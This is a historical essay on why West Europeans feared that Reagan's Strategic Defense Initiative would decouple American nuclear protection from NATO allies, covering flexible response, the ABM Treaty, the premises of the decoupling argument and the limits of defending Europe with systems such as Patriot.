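# European fears that Reagan's missile defense would separate America from its allies, and what they suggest about an AI lead

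## The American nuclear guarantee and Reagan's 1983 proposal

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research program on weapons that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in a televised address on 23 March 1983, and the press immediately nicknamed it "Star Wars". In Western Europe, the proposal raised doubts about the American promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, even though Soviet missiles could destroy American cities as well as European ones. Many Europeans feared that Americans would be less willing to fight for Europe if those missiles no longer threatened them. Others expected that a president with less to lose would find the promise easier to keep.

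### Extended deterrence and flexible response

Deterrence means convincing an enemy that an attack would do him more harm than good. In extended deterrence, a stronger state, the patron, tries to prevent an attack on an ally by promising to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The members of NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949, agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Their treaty did not mention nuclear weapons, but the alliance came to rely on them because the allies would not pay for the armies that might have made them unnecessary.

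According to Pedlow's official history, *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, most Western planners in 1949 believed that the Soviet Union and its satellites had far stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces than the West. In February 1952 the allies set a goal of 96 divisions, counting those they could raise within 90 days of mobilization, but soon found it financially and politically out of reach. American nuclear weapons were cheaper. By November 1954 NATO's Military Committee had concluded that the alliance could not stop a Soviet invasion, even a purely conventional one, unless it used nuclear weapons immediately. This reliance on an early, massive nuclear response was called massive retaliation.

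The promise carried little risk for Americans at first, because the Soviet Union could not deliver a nuclear weapon to the United States. Soviet long-range bombers began to change that in the mid-1950s. In October 1957 a Soviet rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and a rocket that could do that could also carry a warhead to America. The French president Charles de Gaulle held that no American president would exchange Chicago for Lyon, and Pedlow writes that leaders all over Europe secretly began to fear he was right.

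Massive retaliation was also poorly suited to small crises. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded in 1958 that the Western powers withdraw from West Berlin, general nuclear war seemed absurdly out of proportion to a blocked road into the city. President John F. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the allies for stronger conventional forces and more options short of all-out war. France resisted until it left NATO's military structure in 1966, and in December 1967 the other members adopted a strategy called flexible response.

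NATO (1968), in the document numbered MC 14/3, set out three ways of answering an attack:

- Direct defense: defeat the enemy at the level of fighting the enemy has chosen.
- Deliberate escalation: raise the intensity of the war in steps and under control, for example by opening another front, by firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or by striking selected military targets.
- General nuclear response: massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

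NATO did not tell the Soviet Union which response it would choose, or when, so an attacker had to allow for the worst. The document therefore names the threat of escalation as the main deterrent to any attack short of a full nuclear one. The conventional forces in Germany were there to fight, but they also linked any fighting to the nuclear weapons behind them. Strategists use "coupling" for the links that make a war in Europe likely to involve American long-range nuclear forces. Decoupling, which Europeans later feared from SDI, is the weakening of those links until a war could be confined to Europe and spare the American homeland.

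The allies wanted different things from this strategy, and they could all sign it because it was a vague compromise. According to a book chapter, *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'*, West Germans in particular dreaded a conventional battle on their own territory as well as a failure of deterrence, so an American plan to fight longer without nuclear weapons did not clearly reassure them. NATO's conventional forces never grew enough to reduce its reliance on nuclear weapons. In the month after Reagan's speech, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response* (1983) carried a warning that the balance in Europe had tipped further toward the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and that NATO might have to use nuclear weapons early or be overrun.

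### Why parity made the promise harder to believe

Suppose that Soviet armies are winning in Germany and that smaller nuclear steps have failed to stop them. The American president must decide whether to fire long-range missiles at the Soviet Union. In 1954 the president could have done so without much fear for American cities, but by 1970 a Soviet reply would have killed tens of millions of Americans. The president would be accepting those deaths to defend countries an ocean away, and everyone, including the Soviet leadership, could foresee this. Self-deterrence is a patron's resulting reluctance to keep its promise because of what the enemy could do to the patron's own homeland.

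Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union reached parity, a nuclear arsenal roughly equal to the American one. The chapter on flexible response puts it in the early 1960s. Hughes (1990), in *SDI*, puts it in the late 1960s; he was an American air force colonel who had worked on SDI at the United States mission to NATO. The later date fits the numbers better, since McNamara was still telling the allies in May 1962 of "our great nuclear superiority". But the trouble for the guarantee began before parity, when some Soviet weapons could reach America, and it became hard to escape once enough of them could survive an American first strike. *The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler 1991) stresses this second condition, arguing that an invulnerable Soviet deterrent, acquired during the 1960s, undermined massive retaliation. Parity removed the last hope that the United States could fight a nuclear war and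 come out lightly damaged.

Flexible response did not solve this problem, because it added steps before the final decision without making that decision any less frightening. Hughes reports that McNamara in the 1960s and Henry Kissinger in the 1970s knew how fragile the strategy was, and that officials at NATO headquarters strongly opposed reviewing it because they feared what the conclusions might be.

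### How a missile defense works, and what the ABM Treaty forbade

A long-range ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a layered defense attacks it in each stage of the flight. In the boost phase, the first few minutes, the burning rocket is easy to see and still carries all its warheads, so one hit may destroy ten of them. But the defender needs weapons close to the launch site, which for missiles deep inside the Soviet Union meant weapons in space. In mid-course, which lasts about twenty minutes, the warheads coast through space among decoys that are hard to tell from real warheads. In re-entry, the last minute or so, the air strips away the light decoys, but an interceptor on the ground has time to protect only a small area around it. Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of what reaches it, 0.2 × 0.2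 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, gets through. Out of 10,000 warheads that is still 80, enough to wreck a country, and this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently.

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in which each agreed not to deploy a missile defense of its national territory. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, which ruled out the only practical way to attack missiles in their boost phase. Neither country could transfer missile defenses to another state or station them abroad. These limits applied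 only to defenses against "strategic" ballistic missiles and remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The treaty left whole populations undefended on purpose. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. A country that knows it can retaliate has no need to fire first in a crisis, or to build thousands of extra missiles to overwhelm a shield. McNamara had made this case to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, when the Soviet Union was the one building defenses. Kosygin pounded the table and answered that defense was moral and offense immoral. Hughes notes the irony that Reagan's officials later took a position close to Kosygin's.

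Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan, told an interviewer in 1985 that it was "nonsense" to think the treaty embodied a shared theory, and that the two governments had agreed only on the words of a document. He thought the Americans gave up defenses because the technology of the day was expensive and unpromising. On either account, the treaty supported the guarantee to Europe by keeping the Soviet Union open to American missiles, without which the guarantee would have been empty. But it also weakened the guarantee by keeping the United States open to Soviet missiles, which was the reason for doubting it.

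### What Reagan said on 23 March 1983

*The Star Wars Speech* (2004), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimates that 80 percent of Reagan's address concerned rearmament against the Soviet Union. In the prepared text, *Address on Defense* (1983), Reagan listed Soviet advantages in tanks, artillery and missiles, including 1,300 warheads on land-based intermediate-range missiles, a class in which the United States had none. NATO planned to begin deploying American missiles of that class in Europe at the end of the year. Reagan worked on the text with aides for about 72 hours, up to the deadline, according to his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day. Allied governments had no say in it.

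Reagan proposed missile defense near the end of the speech. In the official text of that passage, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said that deterrence by threat of retaliation had worked, but that it was sad to go on depending on it: "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" He asked Americans to imagine destroying Soviet missiles "before they reached our own soil or that of our allies", and called on scientists to find the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". He said this might take until the end of the century or longer. His formal instruction was narrower. It ordered a research and development program, consistent with the ABM Treaty, whose ultimate goal was to remove the threat from strategic nuclear missiles. The program did not cover bombers, cruise missiles or short-range weapons.

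Reagan saw that the allies might worry. He acknowledged that they relied on American offensive power and said the United States would honor its commitments. "Their safety and ours are one," he said, and no new technology would change that. In the meantime, the country would keep its nuclear deterrent and a solid capability for flexible response. This was a pledge about American intentions, and it did not address why Europeans had doubted the guarantee, which was what a president would stand to lose by honoring it.

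Reagan also acknowledged in the speech that defensive systems "paired with offensive systems" could be seen as "fostering an aggressive policy", adding that "no one wants that". A shield that can stop 500 warheads is nearly useless against an attack by 8,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys all but 400 of the enemy's warheads, the same shield may stop all of the retaliation. A mediocre defense is therefore more useful to a country that strikes first, so its rival has reason to fear it even if the owner means no harm. Reagan offered no solution and asked scientists to proceed with the problem "firmly in mind".

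### A research program with several purposes

By the fall of 1983 officials were using the name Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Defense Department set up an SDI Organization in January 1984 under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson. It ran projects on sensors, interceptors, lasers and other technologies, some of them much older than the speech. Supporters and critics both talked about SDI as though it were a single weapon, which never existed, and Hughes blames this habit for much of the confusion. Spending had passed $60 billion by the end of the century without producing an operable system, according to a historical note that George Mason University's history center prints with Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983).

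Reagan wanted the research to produce a population defense, which would protect people across whole countries. But the policy study that Fred Hoffman led for the government after the speech favored a point defense, which would protect particular sites, and gave priority to important military targets. Officials had a reason to prefer this, because Reagan had just told the country that Soviet missiles could destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground, and interceptors around the silos would make such an attack less tempting. Hughes concludes that the defense bureaucracy had in effect decided how to answer the president's challenge before the research was under way.

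Europeans who worried about decoupling had much to fear from a defense of the American population but little from a defense of missile silos. A successful population defense would take American cities out of danger. A silo defense would leave those cities as exposed as they had been since the 1960s and would make the American retaliatory force more secure, which is roughly what flexible response already required.

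SDI acquired further purposes over time. In 1985 senior officials often said the goal was a "thoroughly reliable" defense, while the official argument for SDI was that a defense needed only to make an attacker unsure of success. Others presented the research as insurance in case the Soviet Union broke out of the ABM Treaty. After meeting the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, where the two discussed abolishing ballistic missiles within ten years, Reagan described SDI as insurance to deploy once the missiles were gone. Nitze set two tests for any deployment. The defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the missiles needed to overcome the addition. Some supporters of SDI suspected that the tests were meant to prevent any deployment.

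The administration was promising both to replace the existing strategy and to strengthen it, often in the same year. Reagan kept saying that the country must find another way to deter war, on moral as well as military grounds, while other officials kept assuring the allies that SDI would strengthen deterrence as NATO knew it. The allies could reasonably ask which version of the program they were supposed to judge.

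### The word "strategic"

The name "Strategic Defense Initiative" added to European fears. In the arms control talks between the superpowers, a "strategic" land-based missile was one with a range above 5,500 kilometers, enough to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. The missiles that most worried West Europeans had shorter ranges, so negotiators did not count them as strategic. The SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the American mainland, and Soviet forces had several shorter-range types as well. To a resident of Hamburg, any of these was as serious a threat as an intercontinental missile was to a resident of Chicago.

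Reagan had spoken of allied soil, but in the same sentence he promised to intercept "strategic ballistic missiles". When American officials first explained the program, they talked about the heavy intercontinental missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and said little about the SS-20. Europeans therefore asked whether the shield was only for the American homeland. Their suspicion was partly mistaken, because Soviet intercontinental missiles could also be fired at Europe, so a defense against them would have had some value there. Hughes thinks the program might have been better received if it had been named for the deterrence of ballistic missile attack in general and aimed at missiles of every range, but adds that the dispute was never only about words.

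## The argument that a protected America would stand apart from Europe

Europeans who suspected that Reagan wanted a shield only for the American homeland could complain that it was unfair for them to stay in danger while their ally escaped it. Many also argued that such a shield would put them in more danger than before. This second argument was about "decoupling", a word that people in the 1980s used loosely for several different fears.

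### What decoupling means

Decoupling is a fall in the chance that a war in Europe would involve American long-range nuclear forces and the American homeland. Europe and America are coupled if a Soviet attack on West Germany has a fair chance of ending with missiles landing on Moscow and Chicago. They become less coupled as that chance shrinks and the war becomes more likely to stay in Europe. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise. Even if the president is loyal to the alliance and American soldiers are dying in Germany, decoupling has taken place if the United States has become less likely to launch its missiles from North Dakota.

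Abandonment is desertion by an ally. *NATO, the Subjective Alliance* (Levine, 1988), a RAND study of the alliance's quarrels, describes a small school of Americans who wanted to leave NATO or sharply reduce the commitment to it. Most were on the political right, thought West Europeans were soft on the Soviet Union, and wanted to use American power elsewhere. A president who shared none of these views might also abandon Europe, by deciding in the middle of a war that defending Germany was not worth losing Chicago. That president would be acting because Chicago was in danger, whereas Europeans feared that SDI would decouple America from Europe by making American cities safe.

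Entrapment, the opposite of abandonment, happens when an ally drags a country into a war it does not want. Some Europeans feared this because they thought an American president protected by missile defense might strike the Soviet Union first. They were worried about suffering in a war that America had started rather than about having to fight alone.

Some Europeans also believed that the superpowers would deliberately fight their war in Europe and spare each other's territory. Decoupling could happen without such a plan. The two fears led to opposite reactions to the American intermediate-range missiles that NATO began to deploy in 1983. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the United States presumably had no intention of deploying them until the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised the issue of decoupling in 1977. The missiles reassured people who feared decoupling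 because they could hit Soviet territory from Europe, which would make it harder to keep a European war from reaching the superpowers. Yet a large part of the European public believed that the Americans wanted the missiles to "confine a nuclear war to Europe", a belief that Yost (1982), in *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Atlantic Alliance*, calls false.

### The argument and the people who made it

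Few Europeans set out the whole argument in order. Put together from what they said and wrote, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The Soviet leadership believes the American guarantee because a war in Europe would probably spread to American soil.
2. A missile shield lowers America's exposure to such a war.
3. The shield protects Europe less well than it protects America.
4. A war in Europe alone therefore becomes thinkable.
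5. The Soviet leadership sees this and has less to fear from an attack.
6. So Europe is less safe, even if America is safer.

The argument is older than SDI. Yost, who taught at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed Europeans in 1980 and 1981 and published his article some months before Reagan's speech. His evidence cannot show how anyone reacted to SDI, but it does show that European talk of decoupling did not arise only from annoyance at Reagan's surprise. Yost found settled attitudes that went back to NATO's discussions of an earlier American system in 1967 and 1968. The most common European objection at that time was that missile defense would encourage a "Fortress America" and leave Western Europe alone and vulnerable. Some Europeans already spoke of decoupling, and of nuclear war "at Europe's expense".

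Levine calls the people who held this concern in the 1980s "Couplers", because they wanted above all to keep American nuclear forces tied to the defense of Europe. He counts every European NATO government of the late 1980s among them, along with large parts of the opposition parties in the bigger countries. Some worried more than others. The French had feared decoupling the longest, which was a major reason for de Gaulle's decision to build an independent nuclear force. The British were fairly relaxed. Some West Germans on the right were as alarmed as the French, and others were as calm as the British.

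Lawrence Freedman, a British scholar of nuclear strategy, was blunter than any of these governments. Hughes reports that he warned that the United States was gradually decoupling from Europe. He also warned that defenses beyond those the ABM Treaty already allowed were not in Europe's interest. Freedman thought American leaders were tiring of their long commitment to a Europe that had become strong on its own terms. On this account, SDI was at least as much a symptom of American withdrawal as a cause of it, so his concern was close to a fear of abandonment.

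When Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary and one of SDI's best-known critics, opened a House of Commons debate against the program, he argued that it would make an American first strike more feasible, speed up the arms race and block disarmament (Healey 1986). Those fears are nearer to entrapment, and he did not argue that SDI would decouple America from Europe. His party's policy may explain the omission. Levine notes that Labour officially opposed NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons, and people who want to do without a nuclear guarantee have little reason to mind if it weakens.

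### Premise 1: the war would spread to America

Self-deterrence had made America's exposure to attack look like the weak point of its guarantee to Europe. Europeans who took comfort in that exposure thought less about what a president would choose than about how hard a large war would be to control. Soviet troops would overrun airfields and nuclear depots, commanders would lose contact with their governments, and leaders in each capital would wonder whether the other was about to strike. If Soviet leaders expected America to launch its missiles soon, they would have a reason to hit them first. That strike would put America in a nuclear war whatever its president preferred.

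McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made this point at a 1979 conference of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He said nobody knew that a major battle in Europe would grow into a strategic nuclear war, but the essential point was that "no one can possibly know" it would not. Yost reports that the speech reassured West Europeans, because they preferred a form of deterrence with no boundary between a small war and a total one.

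Bundy attributes deterrence to a risk that nobody can fully control, which supports the premise but raises a problem for the rest of the argument. If deterrence requires only that nobody can rule out escalation, the guarantee never needed escalation to be likely, and a shield that made it less likely but still possible might do little harm. To reach their conclusion, the critics had to assume that Soviet leaders were weighing the odds and would behave differently if the odds fell.

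Europeans had already relied on the American guarantee while the defense secretary in charge of it doubted it. Healey told the broadcaster WGBH that McNamara thought from the moment he took office that strategic retaliation for a conventional attack in Europe "wasn't on", and that nobody in Europe really listened to him. This suggests that European confidence did not rest on American intentions alone.

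Americans had never agreed to be vulnerable for Europe's sake. In Hughes's account of McNamara's thinking, the United States was vulnerable because nobody knew how to prevent it, not because any strategy called for it. Lord Carrington, the British politician who was NATO's secretary general from 1984 to 1988, understood that the European thesis was unwelcome in Washington, and Hughes thinks the American public would have found it self-serving. In Hughes's summary, the allies wanted a United States "vulnerable enough for coupling purposes" but not so vulnerable that it questioned its commitments. That wish was coherent, but nobody could say what the right level of vulnerability was. With thousands of Soviet warheads able to reach America, the level in 1983 was probably far above it.

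### Premise 2: a shield lowers American exposure

Even a shield that could not stop an all-out attack might change a European war. Jan Lodal, an American defense analyst, explained how in a 1980 proposal that Yost discusses. If NATO used battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, the Soviet Union might respond by firing a few warheads at an undefended America. A thin shield would stop those few, so a Soviet leader who wanted to hit America would have to send several thousand, knowing that this would bring massive retaliation. He should therefore hold back. Lodal called this a second "firebreak", a natural stopping point in escalation like the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. He favored the scheme because he thought it would make the guarantee more credible, but he conceded that it would make a war in Europe alone "relatively more likely".

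Colin Gray, a strategist who wanted a much thicker shield, replied that small nuclear strikes did not fit what was known of Soviet military style. If Gray was right, Lodal's shield would have guarded against an attack the Soviet Union was unlikely to make, and only American exposure to a full attack would have mattered.

Missile defense had poor prospects against a full attack. Healey told the Commons that Reagan had never explained how it would stop nuclear bombs carried by aircraft, cruise missiles or ships. He said the Soviet Union could also increase its stock of warheads from about 9,000 to 30,000 within ten years and cut the boost phase of its missiles from five minutes to 50 seconds. Even if a three-layer defense let through only 0.8 percent of warheads, 240 would reach American territory from the larger stock, compared with 72 from the existing one. Hughes cites two American assessments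 with similar conclusions. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1985 that assuring the survival of the American population appeared impossible if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. The Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of American defense specialists, saw "virtually no prospect" in 1986 of an effective population shield before the end of the century.

The United States had also tried to protect itself before. In the 1960s, according to Hughes, it kept more than 2,600 interceptors to defend North America against Soviet bombers, and the alliance tolerated this. The comparison is imperfect, because those interceptors could not stop missiles, so Americans were still exposed.

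The premise of a protected America was true of a population defense, which nobody was close to building. It was nearly false of a defense of missile silos, which Healey expected to remain the American aim for at least 30 years. Europeans who feared decoupling in 1985 were afraid of where the program might lead, and they could cite the president's own description of its goal.

### Premise 3: Europe would have less protection

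In an interview published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, an American diplomat recalled that Europeans saw SDI as a high-technology "Fortress America" that "would protect us, but not them". In West Germany, Hughes reports, Social Democrats in parliament opposed the program outright. Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democratic chancellor, was friendlier to it but insisted that the alliance have no "zones of different security".

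Equal danger had strategic as well as moral value for Europeans. The British analyst Ian Smart, whom Yost cites, gave three reasons why West Europeans had liked the ABM Treaty: it kept the British and French nuclear forces credible, the United States insisted that it did not forbid the transfer of offensive weapons technology to allies, and the United States had not made itself less vulnerable to missiles than its allies were. While every member of the alliance was vulnerable to the same attack, none could think of nuclear war as something that would happen only to the others.

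But Europe and America had never been equally exposed. Soviet tanks could reach Hamburg but not Chicago, and Hughes observes that geography imposed different zones of security. Kohl was trying to preserve an equality that held only for long-range missiles. There was a technical dispute over how far an American system could have protected Europe from shorter-range missiles, but even a perfect shield over both continents would not have ended the problem. Once ballistic missiles could be stopped, Soviet advantages in tanks and men would have mattered more, and they threatened only Europe. Healey complained that Reagan had never explained how abolishing nuclear weapons would control conventional forces.

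Yost's article supports this. He predicted that many West Europeans would suspect decoupling even if the defenses stood in Europe, because protecting NATO's missiles there could make it easier to fight a nuclear war only in Europe. If Europeans would have distrusted a shield over Europe as well as one over America, unequal protection cannot have been their whole complaint. They objected to anything that might confine a war to Europe.

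### Premise 4: a war in Europe alone becomes thinkable

The United States had more than 300,000 troops in Europe, many of them with their families. Most were in West Germany, where a Soviet attack would probably have come. Americans would have been dying from the first day, so no president could have treated the war as Europe's alone.

This answers the fear of abandonment well but the fear of decoupling less well. The troops made it nearly certain that America would be in the war, but not that the war would reach America. A president with an army in danger and a safe homeland might send reinforcements, use nuclear weapons on the battlefield or accept a bad peace without firing a missile at the Soviet Union. West Germans found all of these frightening. Even a war that both superpowers regarded as limited could have destroyed Germany. Schmidt, whom Hughes quotes, called it "a ridiculous illusion"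 to believe that the German army would fight on after nuclear weapons had destroyed Nuremberg or Frankfurt.

The troops were also reassuring only if they stayed. In June 1984 Senator Sam Nunn proposed an amendment that threatened large withdrawals, and the Senate rejected it. Hughes reports that many European critics of SDI saw the program and such proposals as part of the same American drift away from Europe. A president with a shield and few soldiers in Germany would have been much freer to stay out of a European war than one with a shield and many soldiers there.

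### Premise 5: the Soviet leadership has less to fear

The argument holds only if Soviet leaders would notice all this in peacetime and grow bolder. Evidence on this point is scarce, because nobody could ask them which wars they had decided against and why. The British military historian Michael Howard (1985) compared nuclear strategists to theologians, since both deal with "the inherently unverifiable".

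The decoupling argument is strongest for someone who already thinks the American nuclear guarantee is nearly worthless. Suppose that Soviet leaders value the conquest of West Germany at 1 and put the loss of their own country at 100. They would then hold back as long as they thought the chance of American nuclear retaliation was above about 1 percent. A shield that cut this chance from 30 percent to 10 percent would not change their decision, but one that cut it from 3 percent to half a percent would. Gray had a low opinion of the guarantee, and even he allowed that "even incredible threats deter to some extent", though he doubted whether that would be enough in a severe crisis.

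General William Odom, then director of the U.S. National Security Agency, raised a different doubt in a 1985 interview that Hughes cites. Odom found nothing in Soviet military writing that corresponded to the Western theory of deterrence, and thought that a serious Marxist-Leninist would respect only an actual ability to fight and win. If he was right, Soviet leaders paid little attention to the uncertainty that Bundy's listeners relied on, and a shield that reduced it would not have changed their plans much.

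Soviet behavior is hard to reconcile with this premise. Levine lists driving the United States out of Europe among the Soviet aims that most worried the alliance, so Moscow should have welcomed a program that detached America from Europe. Instead, Soviet leaders campaigned against SDI and pressed for limits on it in the arms talks, and Hughes thought its technology impressed them more than it impressed the allies. This proves little by itself, since they had other reasons to oppose SDI, including the danger of an American first strike that Healey described. But that danger is also a reason to doubt decoupling. Soviet leaders who feared a first strike would hardly have felt free to invade Germany, unless that fear drove them to attack early.

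### The conclusion: Europe is less safe

American long-range missiles could enter a European war because events slipped out of control or because the president decided to fire them. A shield makes the first less likely, and its supporters believed it would make the second more likely. Even if every premise held, the conclusion would depend on which effect was larger, and the premises leave that out.

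To take some invented numbers, suppose that without a shield the war has a 20 percent chance of slipping out of control, and that if it does not, there is a 5 percent chance that the president will choose to fire. The combined chance is 24 percent. Suppose a shield then halves the risk of losing control, to 10 percent. If the chance that the president will choose to fire rises to 10 percent, the combined chance falls to 19 percent and Europe loses some of its protection. If it rises to 20 percent, the combined chance is 28 percent and Europe is better protected than before. People who feared decoupling in effect assumed that a president would be almost as reluctant to fire for Europe's sake with a shield as without one.

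European doubts about American protection could do damage whether or not they were justified. A *Foreign Affairs* review of a study of SDI by the Stanford scholar David Holloway summarized the expected effect on European and Asian allies as decoupling, which would lead them to question American guarantees and push them into new nuclear programs. Supporters of SDI insisted that NATO's strategy and the American commitment to Europe remained unchanged, according to a paper of the time that the Nautilus Institute (2012) has put online. Like Reagan's pledge in 1983, these assurances did not address American incentives.

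In March 1985 Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, said the allies had to be sure that the American guarantee would be enhanced "not at the end of the process, but from its very inception". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain voices Europe's qualms about US strategic defense plans*, he also implied that the Soviet Union might react dangerously while a new system still offered very little protection. Howe was concerned about the years before the shield was finished, which Reagan had said might last until the end of the century or longer. He did not claim that a finished shield would decouple America from Europe.

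## Whether the shield could have covered Europe

Helmut Schmidt, the former West German chancellor, complained about unequal protection by asking who would protect Europeans from the SS-20. In *Strategic Defense and America's Allies*, Hamm (1985) confidently argued that a substantial defense of Europe's population was already feasible, and that Europe was in many ways easier to defend than the United States because its people lived close together in a small area. Hamm wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank that campaigned for SDI. His argument was stronger for some Soviet weapons than for others.

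### The weapons that could reach Europe

| Soviet weapon | Range | Flight time | Speed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-21 | 120 km | about 3 minutes | 1 km per second |
| SS-23 | 500 km | 5 to 6 minutes | 2 km per second |
| SS-22 | 960 km | 7 to 8 minutes | 3 km per second |
| SS-20 | about 5,000 km | 10 to 12 minutes to France, about 20 at full range | 4 to 6 km per second |
| Long-range missiles (SS-11, SS-19) | intercontinental | up to 30 minutes | up to 7 km per second |
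| Aircraft and cruise missiles | hundreds to thousands of km | many minutes to hours | mostly under 0.7 km per second |

The ranges of the SS-21, SS-22 and SS-23 come from a second Heritage paper, *Defending America's Allies from Short-Range Soviet Missiles* (1987). The SS-20's flight time to France comes from a French general whom Yost cites. The missile speeds and most of the other times are calculated for unpowered flight along the path that takes the least energy, leaving out air resistance, which slows a warhead further.

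The SS-21, SS-22 and SS-23 could carry nuclear, chemical or conventional warheads. The table includes long-range missiles because Western observers assumed that the Soviet Union aimed about 120 of its SS-11s, and some SS-19s, at Europe. SDI did not cover aircraft or cruise missiles. Hamm mostly proposed countering them with ordinary air defenses, such as fighters with radar that can pick out low-flying targets, anti-aircraft missiles and jamming. Soviet aircraft still mattered to missile defense because they could attack its radars before the missiles arrived.

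### Less time, but slower targets

Before launching an interceptor, the defenders have to detect the launch of the missile, track it, work out where it will land and decide to fire. The United States would have had about half an hour for all this and the interception. The French general thought that at most four of the SS-20's 10 to 12 minutes would be usable. Against shorter-range missiles, the defenders would have only seconds left to launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SDI Proponents Propose European End Run Around the ABM Treaty* (1986), a critical account of the European plans. A senior NATO officer told the Federation that lower-ranking officers would need authority to fire, saying, "I don't like it, but we have to do it."

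That was awkward even with ordinary explosives, but in 1981 the American trade press reported that the Army was considering a nuclear warhead for its interceptor, because a nuclear explosion could make up for poor aim. Yost pointed out that the allies would then have had to agree in advance to nuclear explosions over their own territory, set off automatically by a warning system that might be wrong.

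Slow warheads partly make up for the lost time. Suppose a radar first detects a warhead 80 km away. A long-range missile's warhead, moving at about 7 km per second, covers that distance in 11 seconds, during which an interceptor flying at 1.5 km per second can travel only 17 km. An SS-23 warhead takes about 37 seconds, which gives the same interceptor time to travel 55 km. The real distances are shorter, because crews hesitate and interceptors need time to gain speed, but one battery can still protect a much larger area against the slower missile.

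Short flights also make missiles easier to track. Radars in Europe could watch a short-range missile nearly all the way, whereas the curve of the Earth hides most of a long-range missile's flight from radars on the ground. A short-range missile also spends most or all of its flight in air, where light decoys are little use. The Norwegian analyst Johan Holst, who was not a campaigner for SDI, had judged in 1969 that the technical problem of defending Europe was "probably surmountable" because of the slower warheads. Hamm was therefore right about the shortest-range missiles, provided that NATO could organize itself to fire in time. He was less convincing about the SS-20. He called its warheads much slower than those of long-range missiles, but at full range they are only about a fifth slower, and Yost reported serious doubts that an upgraded anti-aircraft missile could cope with these warheads.

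### What weapons in space could have reached

A space-based defense that attacked a Soviet missile in its boost phase, while its engines were still burning, would have faced the same target whether the missile was headed for Bonn or Boston. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985) put the boost phase of an intercontinental missile at three to five minutes. Space weapons fast enough to attack within that time would have protected Europe from long-range missiles with no extra equipment. They would also have had some chance against the SS-20, which climbed high into space and could be attacked there after its engines stopped.

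A shield in orbit would have missed the shortest-range missiles. Their engines burned for less time than those of longer-range missiles, and the SS-21 and SS-23 stayed inside the atmosphere, which some space weapons could not penetrate. Europe would have remained open to the weapons closest to it, while no comparable missiles threatened the American mainland.

If the Soviet Union had fired at both continents at once, American commanders with a limited stock of weapons in orbit would also have had to choose which rockets to destroy, and Europeans could guess that a president would want those aimed at the United States stopped first. Still, Europe would have gained a good deal from the shield Reagan described, had anyone been able to build it, so the premise of unequal protection is only partly true of that shield. It is almost wholly true of interceptors based on American soil to guard missile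 silos, because they could not have stopped missiles headed for Germany.

### Patriot and the defense of airfields

The quickest way to give Europe a missile defense was to improve an existing weapon, Patriot, a mobile American system for shooting down aircraft. The Army began designing Patriot in 1963 and wanted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles too (Hildreth and Zinsmeister, 1991, *The Patriot Air Defense System and the Search for an Antitactical Ballistic Missile Defense*). Defense Secretary James Schlesinger cancelled that requirement in 1974 to save money. The Army revived it in the 1980s, first changing Patriot's software and then adding a new fuze and a warhead that scattered larger fragments. These changes made Patriot an anti-tactical ballistic missile (ATBM), a defense against the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. The Army ran this work separately from SDI.

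On 11 September 1986, soldiers in New Mexico fired a Lance, a short-range American missile, toward a Patriot unit 50 km away. The crew identified the target as hostile and handed control to the computer. The interceptor hit the Lance 7.5 km up and about 15 km from the Patriot launcher, wrecking its guidance and sending it tumbling. The test showed that a Patriot could intercept one slow missile that its crew was expecting. But a tumbling missile still lands somewhere, so a hit like this may be enough to protect a runway but not a city.

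Lieutenant General John Wall of the Army's Strategic Defense Command told Congress that the improved Patriot "defends a very small area". Hildreth and Zinsmeister write that one battery could defend more than 50 square miles (130 square km). Hamm cites an estimate of about $30 billion for a European system built around 50 to 75 improved Patriots. Congress approved $3.2 billion for all of SDI in 1987. Hamm writes "missiles", but the price makes sense only for batteries, each with a radar, launchers and dozens of missiles. At 130 square km each, 75 batteries would have covered about 4 percent of West Germany. The system would have protected airfields, ports, missile sites and any towns beside them.

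Hamm expected this spillover to protect civilians "considerably". The upgraded Patriot's first war, against Iraq in 1991, suggests he was too hopeful. Hildreth and Zinsmeister report a 44 percent interception rate against Iraqi warheads over Israel, where crews had only partly finished their training and there were too few batteries. An airfield defended at that rate might keep working under conventional attack, but a city would not survive a nuclear attack.

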